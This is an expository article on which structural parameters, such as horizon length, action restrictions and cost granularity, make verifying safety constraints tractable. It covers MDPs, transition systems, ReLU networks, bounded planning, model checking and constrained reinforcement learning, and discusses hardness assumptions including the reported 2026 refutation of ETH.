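# Which structural parameters make verifying AI safety constraints tractable

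## Safety constraints as decision problems

A safety constraint is a condition that every permitted run or output of a system must satisfy. For example, a delivery robot must never use more charge than its battery holds. Verification means deciding, with a guarantee, whether a given system satisfies a given constraint on all permitted inputs or runs. Testing is weaker because it can expose a violation, but even many clean runs don't guarantee that the next one will satisfy the constraint.

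Verification in this sense is a decision problem, a yes-or-no question about an input, which here is a description of the system and the constraint. Complexity theorists study how the time needed to answer such a question grows with the length of the input. For many verification problems, every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Parameterized complexity, which began with work by Rod Downey and Michael Fellows in the 1990s, also takes into account a parameter, a number measured on a problem instance other than its total size, such as the number of steps in a plan or the number of inputs to a neural network. If the exponential part of the running time depends only on the parameter, verification is tractable for large systems with a small parameter, even if the general problem is hard.

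### Three models

Planning under uncertainty usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). *Faster Algorithms for Quantitative Analysis of Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) describes an MDP as a one-player game on a graph. At some states the player picks the next state, and at the others the next state is drawn at random with fixed probabilities. A strategy is a rule for the player's choices.

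Adding a cost for each move and a budget turns this into a safety question. Suppose a robot has three legs to drive and 12 units of charge. On each leg it can take the main road, which uses 3 units, or a short cut, which uses 1 unit with probability 0.9 and 6 units otherwise. Taking all three short cuts uses 4.5 units on average, but with probability 0.028 at least two of them use 6 units and the total exceeds 12. An anytime constraint requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every step with probability one, so it rules out this strategy. It allows the robot to take short cuts until one uses 6 units and then keep to the main road, which uses at most 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 units. This strategy depends on how much charge the robot has used, so a state of the problem has to record both the robot's location and that amount.

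A transition system consists of states, permitted moves between them, a starting state and a set of forbidden states. It has no probabilities, and it is safe if no sequence of moves leads from the start to a forbidden state. A level crossing needs six states, since the train is away, near or on the crossing and the gate is open or closed. The forbidden state has the train on the crossing and the gate open. If the design lets a train enter before the gate has shut, the system can reach that state from the start in two moves. A computer can search six states almost instantly, and it can search any graph written out in full in time proportional to the graph's size. But engineers rarely write out the graph. They write a program or a circuit, which can have up to $2^n$ states if it has $n$ bits of memory. A system of thirty independent crossings has $6^{30}$ states, about $2 \times 10^{23}$.

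The third model is the ReLU network, a neural network in which each hidden neuron outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) defines the verification question as whether the network maps every point of a given input set into a given output set. Typically the input set is a box or a ball, and linear inequalities describe the output set.

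Suppose a network has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons that compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The output is their sum, which equals the distance between the inputs and so never exceeds 1. Suppose the constraint requires the output to stay below 1.5. Bounding each neuron separately and adding the bounds doesn't prove this, because each neuron can reach 1 and the bounds add up to 2. A proof has to distinguish cases. When $x_1 \geq x_2$, the output is $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1, and the case $x_2 \geq x_1$ is symmetrical. Within each case the network is a linear function, so linear programming can check the constraint quickly. The difficulty is the number of cases, since $m$ neurons allow up to $2^m$ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

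### Finding a violation and proving that there is none

A single permitted input that violates the constraint proves that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network. In general, there is no comparable evidence that a network is safe. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have short witnesses, meaning evidence of length polynomial in the input that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a ReLU network, "does some permitted input violate the constraint?" is in NP. The opposite question, "is the network safe?", is in coNP, the class of problems obtained by swapping the yes and no answers of problems in NP. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. Verification of ReLU networks is coNP-hard, so it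 has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable.

Froese and colleagues give an example of the asymmetry. A layer of ReLU neurons is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, which matters wherever someone needs to recover the input. To show that a layer is not injective, it is enough to name the set of neurons that are active on one suitable region of inputs. If the weights of those neurons have too low a rank, which a standard computation can confirm, the input can move in some direction without changing the output. Deciding whether a layer is injective, however, is coNP-complete. If every injective layer had a short proof of its injectivity, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. Particular safe systems may still have short proofs, as the two-neuron network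 above does, and designers can aim for such systems.

In transition systems, even a violation can lack a short witness. For example, a controller's memory might be a 40-bit counter that starts at zero, increases by one at each step, and must never reach all ones. This system can be described in a line or two, but the only run to the forbidden state takes $2^{40} - 1$ steps, about 1.1 trillion. Questions about systems described this compactly are typically in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size and no limit on time. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

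Linear temporal logic describes properties of a system's runs with words such as "always" and "eventually", and checking a system against a formula in it is PSPACE-complete. Engineers work around this with bounded model checking, which looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen size. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (de Haan and Szeider, 2013) explains this approach in terms of parameters. A counterexample of bounded size is a short witness, so the search translates into SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. SAT is NP-complete, but modern solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The guarantee is weaker, because when the search finds nothing, longer violations remain possible unless a separate argument excludes them.

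The length of an input also depends on the notation for numbers. A budget of 1,000,000 takes 20 bits in binary but a million marks in unary, which uses one mark per unit. When the robot's costs are whole numbers, we can solve its problem with a table that has one row per leg and one column for each amount from 0 to the budget. The table's size is polynomial in the input length if the budget is in unary but exponential if it is in binary, because each further bit doubles the number of columns. Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target, is likewise NP-hard in binary but solvable in polynomial time in unary. Complexity theorists call such a problem weakly NP-hard, and they call a problem strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard with its numbers in unary.

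### What a small parameter can buy

In a parameterized problem, each input $I$ comes with a number $k$. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot |I|^c$, where $f$ is a computable function and the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. It is in the larger class XP if some algorithm solves it in time $|I|^{f(k)}$. This running time is polynomial for each fixed $k$, but the degree may grow with $k$.

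Two graph problems show the difference. Vertex Cover asks for $k$ points in a network that between them touch every link, as when a museum posts $k$ guards at junctions so that each corridor has a guard at one end or both. A search can start from any unguarded corridor. One of its ends must get a guard, so the search tries each end in turn and continues with $k - 1$ guards. After $k$ rounds there are at most $2^k$ branches, and the search takes time proportional to $n \cdot k \cdot 2^k$ on $n$ points. CLIQUE asks for $k$ points that are all linked to one another. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other. Trying all groups of $k$ takes on the order of $n^k$ steps, and no known method makes the exponent of $n$ independent of $k$.

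For $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, $2^k \cdot n$ is 1,024,000, and a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes in about a millisecond. On the same machine, $n^k = 10^{30}$ steps take about 30 trillion years. Counting each group of ten only once reduces the work to $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups, which still take about eight million years. If $n$ doubles, $2^k \cdot n$ doubles and $n^k$ grows by a factor of 1,024. De Haan and Szeider consider a running time of $n^k$ impractical once $k$ exceeds 3 or so, so they do not count membership in XP as tractability.

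The W-hierarchy is a sequence of classes W[1], W[2] and so on that lie between FPT and XP. They are defined using the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit can be made to output "true" by setting exactly $k$ of its inputs to true. The level in the hierarchy is the largest number of gates with more than two inputs on any path through the circuit. CLIQUE is complete for W[1], which makes it the standard hard problem of the field. Complexity theorists believe that no problem hard for any of these classes is FPT.

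A parameter can also be useless on its own. A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard even when the parameter is fixed at some constant. One example is colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ, with the number of colours as the parameter. This problem is already NP-complete for three colours, so it is not in XP unless P = NP.

Researchers prove a verification problem W[1]-hard by translating CLIQUE, or another W[1]-hard problem, into it. The translation must preserve the answer, run in FPT time, and keep the new parameter below some function of the old parameter alone. An FPT algorithm for the verification problem would then give one for CLIQUE, which would translate the graph and solve the resulting problem.

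A familiar translation from CLIQUE to Vertex Cover violates the condition on the parameter. A group of $k$ people are all friends exactly when every link in the network of *non*-friendships involves at least one of the other $n - k$ people. This turns CLIQUE into Vertex Cover in polynomial time, which proves Vertex Cover NP-hard. But the new parameter, $n - k$, grows with $n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$ it is 990, and an algorithm that takes $2^{990}$ steps is no help with CLIQUE. The translation is therefore not a parameterized reduction, and it is consistent with Vertex Cover being FPT.

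An FPT result can be of little practical use because the definition does not limit how large $f$ can be. In Binary Distinct Vectors, the task is to choose $p$ columns of a table of zeros and ones so that all rows remain distinct. The problem is FPT, but in the survey part of *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Molter (2026) lists a doubly exponential lower bound of roughly $2^{2^p}$, which has 309 digits for $p = 10$.

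Hardness results concern the worst inputs of each size, and the systems people build may be far easier to verify. Strategy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs, can need exponentially many rounds in theory, but Asadi and colleagues report that it almost always stops after a few on real models. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP were proved, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

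### The assumptions behind hardness results

Nobody has proved that CLIQUE or any NP-complete problem lacks a fast algorithm. Hardness results in this area depend on assumptions, some of which turned out to be false in autumn 2026.

| Typical statement | Assumption behind it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hard or para-NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm (for para-NP-hard problems, not even for each fixed $k$) | P ≠ NP | Open |
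| W[1]-hard, so not FPT | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
| No algorithm in time $2^{o(n)}$ | Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | False |
| No algorithm in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$ | Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) | Open |

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH, the hypothesis that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of clauses with three variables each. OpenAI refuted ETH on October 26, 2026, with an algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave an independent refutation at almost the same time. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both companies also produced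 proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These results also refute SETH, a stronger hypothesis that implies ETH and that *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) still called "a well-accepted hypothesis" in January.

Other assumptions proved false in the same weeks. Earlier in October, Anthropic had lowered the exponent for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, from 2 to 1.9992, and the exponent for all-pairs shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes both algorithms. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted a similar assumption about cliques in hypergraphs, where one link can join three or more points.

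The new 3-SAT algorithm changes little for anyone who has to verify a system today. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent for a million variables would still be about $0.97n$. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm also brings nothing new for Subset Sum, a close relative of the budget question, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. ETH implied that CLIQUE has no algorithm in time $f(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$, which may well be true but now needs another argument.

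Most of the exact lower bounds survive in slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990 and prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because their exponent is smaller than $n$ by a factor less than any fixed power of $n$. For the injectivity problem, Froese and colleagues had used ETH to rule out time $2^{o(m+d)}$ for a layer with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs. Their chain of translations from 3-SAT enlarges an instance only by a constant factor, so SH still rules out $2^{(m+d)^{1-\varepsilon}}$. SH cannot separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor. To keep those distinctions and the bound for CLIQUE, Stefan Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis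 about a version of CLIQUE on a square grid.

Molter recovers many of the old bounds from FPT ≠ W[1] alone. Naming $k$ of $n$ vertices takes about $k \log_2 n$ bits, or 100 bits for ten vertices out of a thousand. Suppose a reduction turns CLIQUE into a problem whose parameter $p$ is about $k \log_2 n$. An algorithm that runs in time $2^p$ then takes about $n^k$ steps, no better than trying every set of $k$ vertices. If the exponent grew more slowly than $p$, it would fall below $p/k$ for large enough $p$. The running time would then be less than $2^{p/k}$, which is about $n$, and CLIQUE would be FPT. The argument requires that how large $p$ must be can be computed from $k$.

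How far to trust the two remaining separations, P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], is partly a matter of judgement. In notes published in Computational Complexity as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), but written two years earlier, William Gasarch argues that the case for P ≠ NP rests on more than failed attempts, because a fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. He saw no comparable theorem behind 3SUM, shortest paths or ETH, which are the conjectures that fell. FPT ≠ W[1] has some of the same backing as P ≠ NP, since an FPT algorithm for CLIQUE would give one for every problem in W[1]. But it also lost some support when ETH fell, because ETH implied it and because M[1], a smaller class inside W[1], collapsed into FPT along with ETH. A W[1]-hardness result is therefore still good evidence against an FPT algorithm, though somewhat weaker than NP-hardness is against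 a polynomial-time one.

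## The time horizon

The horizon is the number of steps that a check covers. A safety engineer can often choose it, for example by asking whether an agent can do harm within its next ten actions. Whether a short horizon makes checking easy depends mostly on how many different moves the system can make at each step.

### Plans of bounded length

STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s, describes a state by a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, facts that it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which every goal fact has its required value.

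Suppose a software agent has access to a company's server. Reading a configuration file has no precondition and gives the agent the administrator's password. The password is a precondition for two further actions, switching off the backups and deleting the database. If the goal is "backups off and database deleted", the shortest plan has three actions. Because this goal is a forbidden state, any plan that reaches it is a violation, and the system is safe exactly when no such plan exists.

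With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ states, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Bounded planning limits the search to plans of at most $k$ actions. If the agent has $m$ actions to choose from, trying all sequences takes about $m^k$ steps. For 50 actions there are about 310 million sequences of length 5 and about $10^{17}$ of length 10. If actions have costs, the number of different totals a planner must track can also grow with the horizon.

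In 1999 Downey, Fellows and Ulrike Stege proved that bounded planning is W[1]-hard with $k$ as the parameter, and they conjectured that it is W[1]-complete. In *The Complexity of Planning Revisited*, Bäckström, Chen and colleagues (2012) showed that it is W[2]-complete, one level higher. Their hardness proof starts from Hitting Set, the W[2]-complete problem of choosing $k$ people so that every committee in a given collection includes at least one of them. The translation creates one fact for each committee, false at the start and true in the goal, and one action for each person, which makes the facts for all that person's committees true. The actions have no preconditions, so a plan of $k$ actions amounts to a choice of $k$ people.

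This translation leaves $k$ unchanged, so a planner that ran in time $n^{k/2}$ would solve Hitting Set equally fast. W[2]-hardness rules out only an exponent that doesn't depend on $k$. Exhaustive search is still probably close to the best possible in general, because the known algorithms for Hitting Set improve little on trying every choice of $k$ people.

### Restrictions on the actions

Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues (2013), in *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning*, classified bounded planning under many restrictions, including these:

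| Restriction on the actions | With plan length $k$ as parameter | Without a parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | W[2]-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One effect each | W[1]-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No preconditions, any number of effects | W[2]-complete | NP-complete |
| No preconditions, at most $e$ effects, for a fixed $e \geq 3$ | W[1]-complete | NP-complete |
| No preconditions, at most two effects | FPT | NP-complete |
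| No preconditions, one effect | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Post-unique | FPT | NP-hard |

When each action has one effect, a plan of $k$ actions changes at most $k$ facts, and a check can ignore most of the others. This restriction lowers planning from W[2] to W[1], a difference that does not appear when the problem is classified without a parameter. Engineers who planned on-board operations for spacecraft found that single-effect actions were often enough, but the restriction does not make planning FPT.

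In *Parameterized Complexity and Kernel Bounds for Hard Planning Problems*, Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues (2012) found that for actions without preconditions, the boundary lies between two effects and three. With two effects, an action may repair one fact and spoil another, which a later action then has to repair. For example, if one action repairs A but spoils B, another repairs B but spoils C, and a third repairs C and spoils nothing, the agent takes them in that order to repair A. This can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each spoiled fact to the fact that the same action repairs, and an arrow from a common root to each fact that some action repairs without side effects. The plan then corresponds to the path from the root through C and B to A.

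In general, finding the shortest plan means finding the smallest set of arrows that connects the root to every fact that starts out wrong, which is the Directed Steiner Tree problem. Since $k$ arrows can reach at most $k$ facts, an algorithm can build the solution over subsets of the wrong facts, of which there are at most $2^k$. This correspondence fails for an action that repairs two facts at once, so a preliminary step replaces every action with a chain of about $k+3$ actions. This raises the length bound to $k(k+3)+1$, which still depends only on $k$.

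Actions with three effects are enough to encode CLIQUE. In a version that is also W[1]-complete, the people in a friendship network are divided into $k$ groups, and the task is to choose one person from each group so that all $k$ are friends with one another. Each friendship between people in different groups becomes an action that ticks off that pair of groups and marks both friends. Each person becomes an action that removes that person's mark. The goal is to tick off every pair of groups and leave nobody marked. Ticking off all pairs takes $k(k-1)/2$ actions. If the plan may contain only $k$ more, it can clear only $k$ people, one in each group, so all the friendships it used must be among those $k$ people. For $k = 10$, the plan has $45 + 10 = 55$ actions.

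Here the plan length grows roughly as $k^2/2$. Even if CLIQUE needs an exponent proportional to $k$, the translation shows only that planning needs an exponent proportional to $\sqrt{k'}$ for plans of length $k'$. Planning with three effects may therefore be much easier than the general case, although it is not FPT unless FPT = W[1].

A post-unique system has at most one action that gives a variable any particular value. For instance, only one command opens a given valve. A planner can therefore start from an empty plan and repeatedly find an unmet precondition or goal. Only one action can supply it, so the planner only has to choose where to insert that action. If the plan can have at most $k$ actions, there are at most $k$ insertions with at most $k$ positions for each, which gives about $k^k$ partial plans. For $k = 10$ that is 10 billion, however many actions the system has. Trying every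 sequence of ten actions in a system with 100 actions would take $10^{20}$ attempts.

Bäckström and colleagues had reached the same classification in 2012 by a different method. They showed that a small change to a well-known planner, published by David McAllester and David Rosenblitt in 1991, makes it an FPT algorithm for post-unique systems. Their bound on the size of its search tree is $2 \cdot 2^{(k+2)^2}(k+2)^{(k+1)^2}$, which is about $10^{19}$ for $k = 3$, whereas $k^k$ is 27. Both algorithms still count as FPT.

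The original planner needs no change if every action has a bounded number of preconditions and only a bounded number of actions produce each effect. Many versions of LOGISTICS, a package-delivery benchmark from planning competitions, meet both conditions. Bäckström and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why planners often do better in practice than the theory predicts.

### The limits of preprocessing

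An obvious way to exploit a short horizon is to simplify the system before searching. Every FPT problem has a kernel, an equivalent instance whose size depends only on $k$ and which a computer can produce in polynomial time. Vertex Cover has a small kernel. In the museum with $k$ guards, a junction with more than $k$ corridors must get a guard, because otherwise each of its corridors would need one at the far end. Once those junctions have guards, the remaining guards can cover at most $k^2$ corridors, so if more than that are left, the answer is no. For ten guards, the computer has to search at most 100 corridors, however large the museum is.

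Some restrictions make planning FPT but leave it NP-hard without a parameter. Bäckström and colleagues proved that none of these has a kernel of size polynomial in $k$ unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP and coNP, collapses to its third level, which few theorists expect.

The proof combines $t$ post-unique planning problems, each with length bound $k$, into a single post-unique problem that has a plan exactly when at least one of the $t$ problems has one. Bäckström and colleagues calculate that the new length bound is only $k + 1 + 6\lceil \log_2 t \rceil$, or $k + 61$ for a thousand problems. A polynomial kernel would shrink the combined problem in polynomial time to a size that hardly depends on $t$, in effect discarding most of the thousand problems without changing the answer.

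This means that when checking a large system over ten steps, no fast simplification is guaranteed to leave a small problem. The search may have to use the full description at every node, which multiplies the running time by a polynomial factor but still allows it to be FPT. Simplification can still work well on particular systems.

### Unrolling a system into a formula

STRIPS lists its actions one by one, but a circuit with $m$ input bits can make up to $2^m$ different moves at each step, which is too many to list when $m = 64$. Such a circuit can be hard to check even over a single step. For example, it might set an alarm bit exactly when its input satisfies some Boolean formula, and checking whether that bit can be set in the next step then means solving SAT. Safety checking for circuits is therefore para-NP-hard with the horizon as the parameter, so a short horizon does not help by itself.

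Bounded model checking leaves the choice of inputs to a SAT solver. The engineer describes the system with three formulas: Init is true of starting states, Step is true of pairs of states with a permitted move between them, and Bad is true of forbidden states. Unrolling the system for $k$ steps gives

$$\mathrm{Init}(s_0) \wedge \mathrm{Step}(s_0, s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathrm{Step}(s_{k-1}, s_k) \wedge \big(\mathrm{Bad}(s_0) \vee \dots \vee \mathrm{Bad}(s_k)\big).$$

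Each $s_i$ is a separate copy of the system's state bits, so the formula grows in proportion to $k$. For the faulty level crossing, the formula is satisfiable at $k = 2$, and the satisfying assignment gives the two moves that let a train onto the crossing while the gate is open.

De Haan and Szeider point out that engineers use the method on hardware and software at industrial scale. It also handles temporal-logic constraints that only an infinite run can violate, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". If a finite system can violate such a constraint, it has a violating run that ends in a loop, so the formula can require that $s_k$ lead back to an earlier state.

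When the formula is unsatisfiable, no run violates the constraint within $k$ steps, but one could still violate it at step $k + 1$. For the 40-bit counter that must never reach all ones, a check with $k = 1{,}000$ uses 40,040 state variables and finds no violation. No check with $k$ below $2^{40} - 1$ finds one.

A completeness threshold is a number of steps within which a violation must appear if the system has one at all, so checking that many steps extends the guarantee to all times. The number of states minus one always qualifies, because a shortest run to a forbidden state never visits a state twice. For one level crossing, that gives 5 steps. Thirty independent crossings that move one at a time have about $2 \times 10^{23}$ states, but 150 steps are enough because each crossing can reach any of its reachable states in at most 5 moves. The counter has no threshold below $2^{40} - 1$.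 Computing the smallest threshold is hard in general, so engineers usually use an upper bound that they can derive from the system's structure.

Another method, $k$-induction, uses two SAT queries and does not need a threshold. The base case checks that the first $k$ states of every run are safe. The induction step checks that any $k$ safe states in a row, whether or not the system can reach them, lead only to another safe state. If both checks succeed, every run is safe forever.

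Suppose a three-bit counter runs from 0 to 4 and then returns to 0, and 7 is the forbidden state. The counter never reaches 5, but from 5 it would go to 6 and then 7. The induction step fails for $k = 1$ because 6 is safe and leads to 7. It fails for $k = 2$ because 5 and 6 are both safe and lead in sequence to 7. It succeeds for $k = 3$ because no state leads to 5. An engineer could also strengthen the constraint to "the counter is at most 4", which passes at $k = 1$ and implies the original.

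If unreachable safe states form a loop with an exit to a forbidden state, the induction step fails for every $k$. Requiring the $k$ states to be distinct excludes paths that repeat the loop, and $k$-induction then proves or refutes the safety constraint on every finite system for some $k$. That $k$ can be exponential in the number of state bits.

### A small network applied many times

The same questions arise for a neural controller in a closed loop, with real numbers in place of bits. In each round, the controller receives a measurement and issues a command, and the machine responds. If a ReLU network $N$ describes one round, the state after $k$ rounds is $N$ applied $k$ times to the initial state.

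Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, determined how hard such loops are to check when $N$ has only four neurons in each hidden layer. The state is four numbers between 0 and 1. The problem is to decide whether at least one point in a given starting box reaches a given target box within $T$ applications of $N$. If the target box contains the dangerous states, reaching it violates the safety constraint.

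The problem is NP-complete if the input gives $T$ in unary, NEXP-complete if it gives $T$ in binary, and undecidable if there is no bound. NEXP is the counterpart of NP that allows exponentially long witnesses and exponential time to check them. It is provably larger than NP, so the binary case has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. In the unbounded case, no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs.

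The notation for $T$ matters because simulating the loop step by step takes time polynomial in the input length if $T$ is written in unary, but exponential if it is written in binary. If simulating every step is practical, the problem is effectively the unary case. Limiting the horizon to one step does not make the problem easy, because checking a single application of a width-4 network is already NP-complete.

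The proof shows that a suitable network, applied repeatedly, can carry out any computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. For each Turing machine, Bournez and colleagues construct a width-4 network that simulates it when applied repeatedly. If the target box corresponds to the halting state, checking whether the network reaches the target would decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

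The network has to hold an entire tape in one or two numbers. Bournez and colleagues write the tape in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, an encoding that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1991. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Binary doesn't work because the tapes 0111… and 1000… would both become one half. Reading the first symbol would then require a function that jumps at that point, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions.

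Numbers that begin with the digit 1 now lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so a continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 in the gap. For example, $4\max(0, x - \tfrac12) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac34)$ equals 0 on the lower range and 1 on the upper, so two ReLU neurons can read a symbol. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit deletes that symbol. For instance, $4 \times 55/64 - 3 = 7/16$, which is 0.13 in base 4 and stands for the tape 01. Adding a digit and then dividing by 4 puts its symbol at the front. Moving along the tape means deleting a symbol from one number and adding it to another. The first of the four coordinates holds the tape to the left of the machine's position, the second holds the internal state and the rest of the tape, and the third is scratch space.

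The fourth coordinate deals with starting points that encode no tape. A box of starting points contains numbers with the digits 0 and 2, and no continuous function can turn all of them into valid codes without sending them all to the same one. So the network checks each digit as it comes up. An invalid digit pushes the fourth coordinate above zero, where it stays. Since the target box requires this coordinate to be zero, a run that uses an invalid digit cannot reach the target.

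The construction depends on exact arithmetic. Each deletion multiplies any error by 4, and a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds only about 26 base-4 digits. A controller on real hardware has finitely many states, so checking it for all time is decidable in principle, though the check may be far too slow. The problem stays hard even when small errors in the answer are allowed. Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the worst value a loop can produce, to within any fixed error below 1/4, is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable in the same three cases. For common smooth activation functions such as tanh, they prove that a version of the problem with a built-in tolerance is NP-complete at width 6 when $T$ is in unary.

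No tool can certify every neural control loop for all time under exact arithmetic, even if the network is narrow. Particular loops can be much easier to verify. The simulation behind this result works by amplifying small differences between states until they determine what happens next. Bournez and colleagues expect loops that never move two states further apart to avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but they have not proved it.

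Engineers can also use the idea behind $k$-induction with $k = 1$. They look for a region that contains every starting point and no forbidden state, and that $N$ maps into itself. If linear inequalities describe the region, they can check this last property with an ordinary verification query about one application of the network. If it holds, the state stays in the region at every later step and never becomes forbidden.

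## The granularity of costs

When actions have costs, a planner must track how much an agent has spent. Ten purchases of up to 100 dollars each have 1,001 possible totals if prices are in whole dollars, and 100,001 if they are in cents. Planning within a strict budget is NP-hard in general, but it is tractable when the number of possible totals is small.

### Constraints on spending

A constrained MDP adds costs and one or more budgets to an MDP. At each of $H$ steps, the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and incurs a cost $c_h$. The task is to find a policy, or strategy, that earns the highest expected total reward while satisfying a constraint on the costs. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) sets out the main kinds of constraint. The third column below applies them to the delivery robot when it takes all three short cuts, which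 uses 4.5 of its 12 units of charge on average.

| Constraint | Requirement for a budget $B$ | Three short cuts | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The expected total is at most $B$ | Satisfied | Polynomial time |
| Chance | The total exceeds $B$ with probability at most $\delta$ | Satisfied if $\delta \geq 0.028$ | NP-hard |
| Almost-sure | The final total is at most $B$ with probability 1 | Violated | NP-hard |
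| Anytime | Every running total is at most $B$ with probability 1 | Violated | NP-hard |

Linear programming solves the expectation case if the policy may choose actions at random. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard there too.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) is the first formal study of anytime constraints. One of its examples is a car on a long drive, which needs fuel at every point along the road, not just on average. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so the running total can fall as well as rise. An anytime constraint never lets the agent exceed its budget, while an almost-sure constraint allows it if the total is certain to be back within budget by the end. If no cost is negative, the two are equivalent.

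Checking a given policy against an anytime constraint is easy if the policy looks only at the current state and the step number. A computer works backwards from the last step and finds, for each state, how much higher the running total of costs could still go. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, points out that a similar pass finds the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which shows whether any policy can stay within a single budget. It is hard to determine whether a safe policy can also earn at least a given reward.

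### Knapsack

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the question is whether some set of items has a total value of at least $V$ and a total weight of at most $B$. McMahan and Zhu turn this into a constrained MDP with one state and two actions, "take" and "leave". At step $h$ the agent decides whether to take item $h$. Taking it gives a reward equal to the item's value and a cost equal to its weight, while leaving it gives zero for both.

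Suppose a courier robot with 10 units of battery charge gets three job offers in turn. The first job pays 9 and uses 6 units, and the other two each pay 7 and use 5 units. If the robot accepts the first job, it earns 9 but has only 4 units left, too few for another job. If it declines the first job, it can do the other two and earn 14, using all 10 units. There are eight ways to accept or decline three offers, and about $10^{15}$ ways to accept or decline 50.

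Choosing at random doesn't help the agent. The constraint has to hold with probability one, so wherever a safe policy randomises, every action it might take is safe, and the agent can take the one with the highest expected reward. A safe policy worth at least $V$ therefore exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. This makes the planning problem NP-hard even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs, so it is para-NP-hard with the number of states and actions as the parameter.

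But knapsack is only weakly NP-hard, so when the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can solve it quickly by filling in a table with one column for each possible total.

### Keeping a running total

To use such a table in an MDP, the planner has to let the agent's choices depend on the cost it has incurred so far. McMahan and Zhu show that a policy without this memory can be arbitrarily bad. In the first step of their example, the agent incurs a cost of either zero or the whole budget $B$, with equal probability. In the second step, it can choose an action with cost $B$ and reward $x$, or one with no cost and no reward. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the reward only when that cost was zero, and earns $x/2$ on average. Without that memory, it can never take the reward without risking going over budget, so it earns nothing.

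An expectation constraint does not solve this problem. An agent that buys with probability one half spends $B$ on average, but one time in four it spends $2B$. If the designer cuts the budget to $B/2$ to make the policy safe, the agent never buys.

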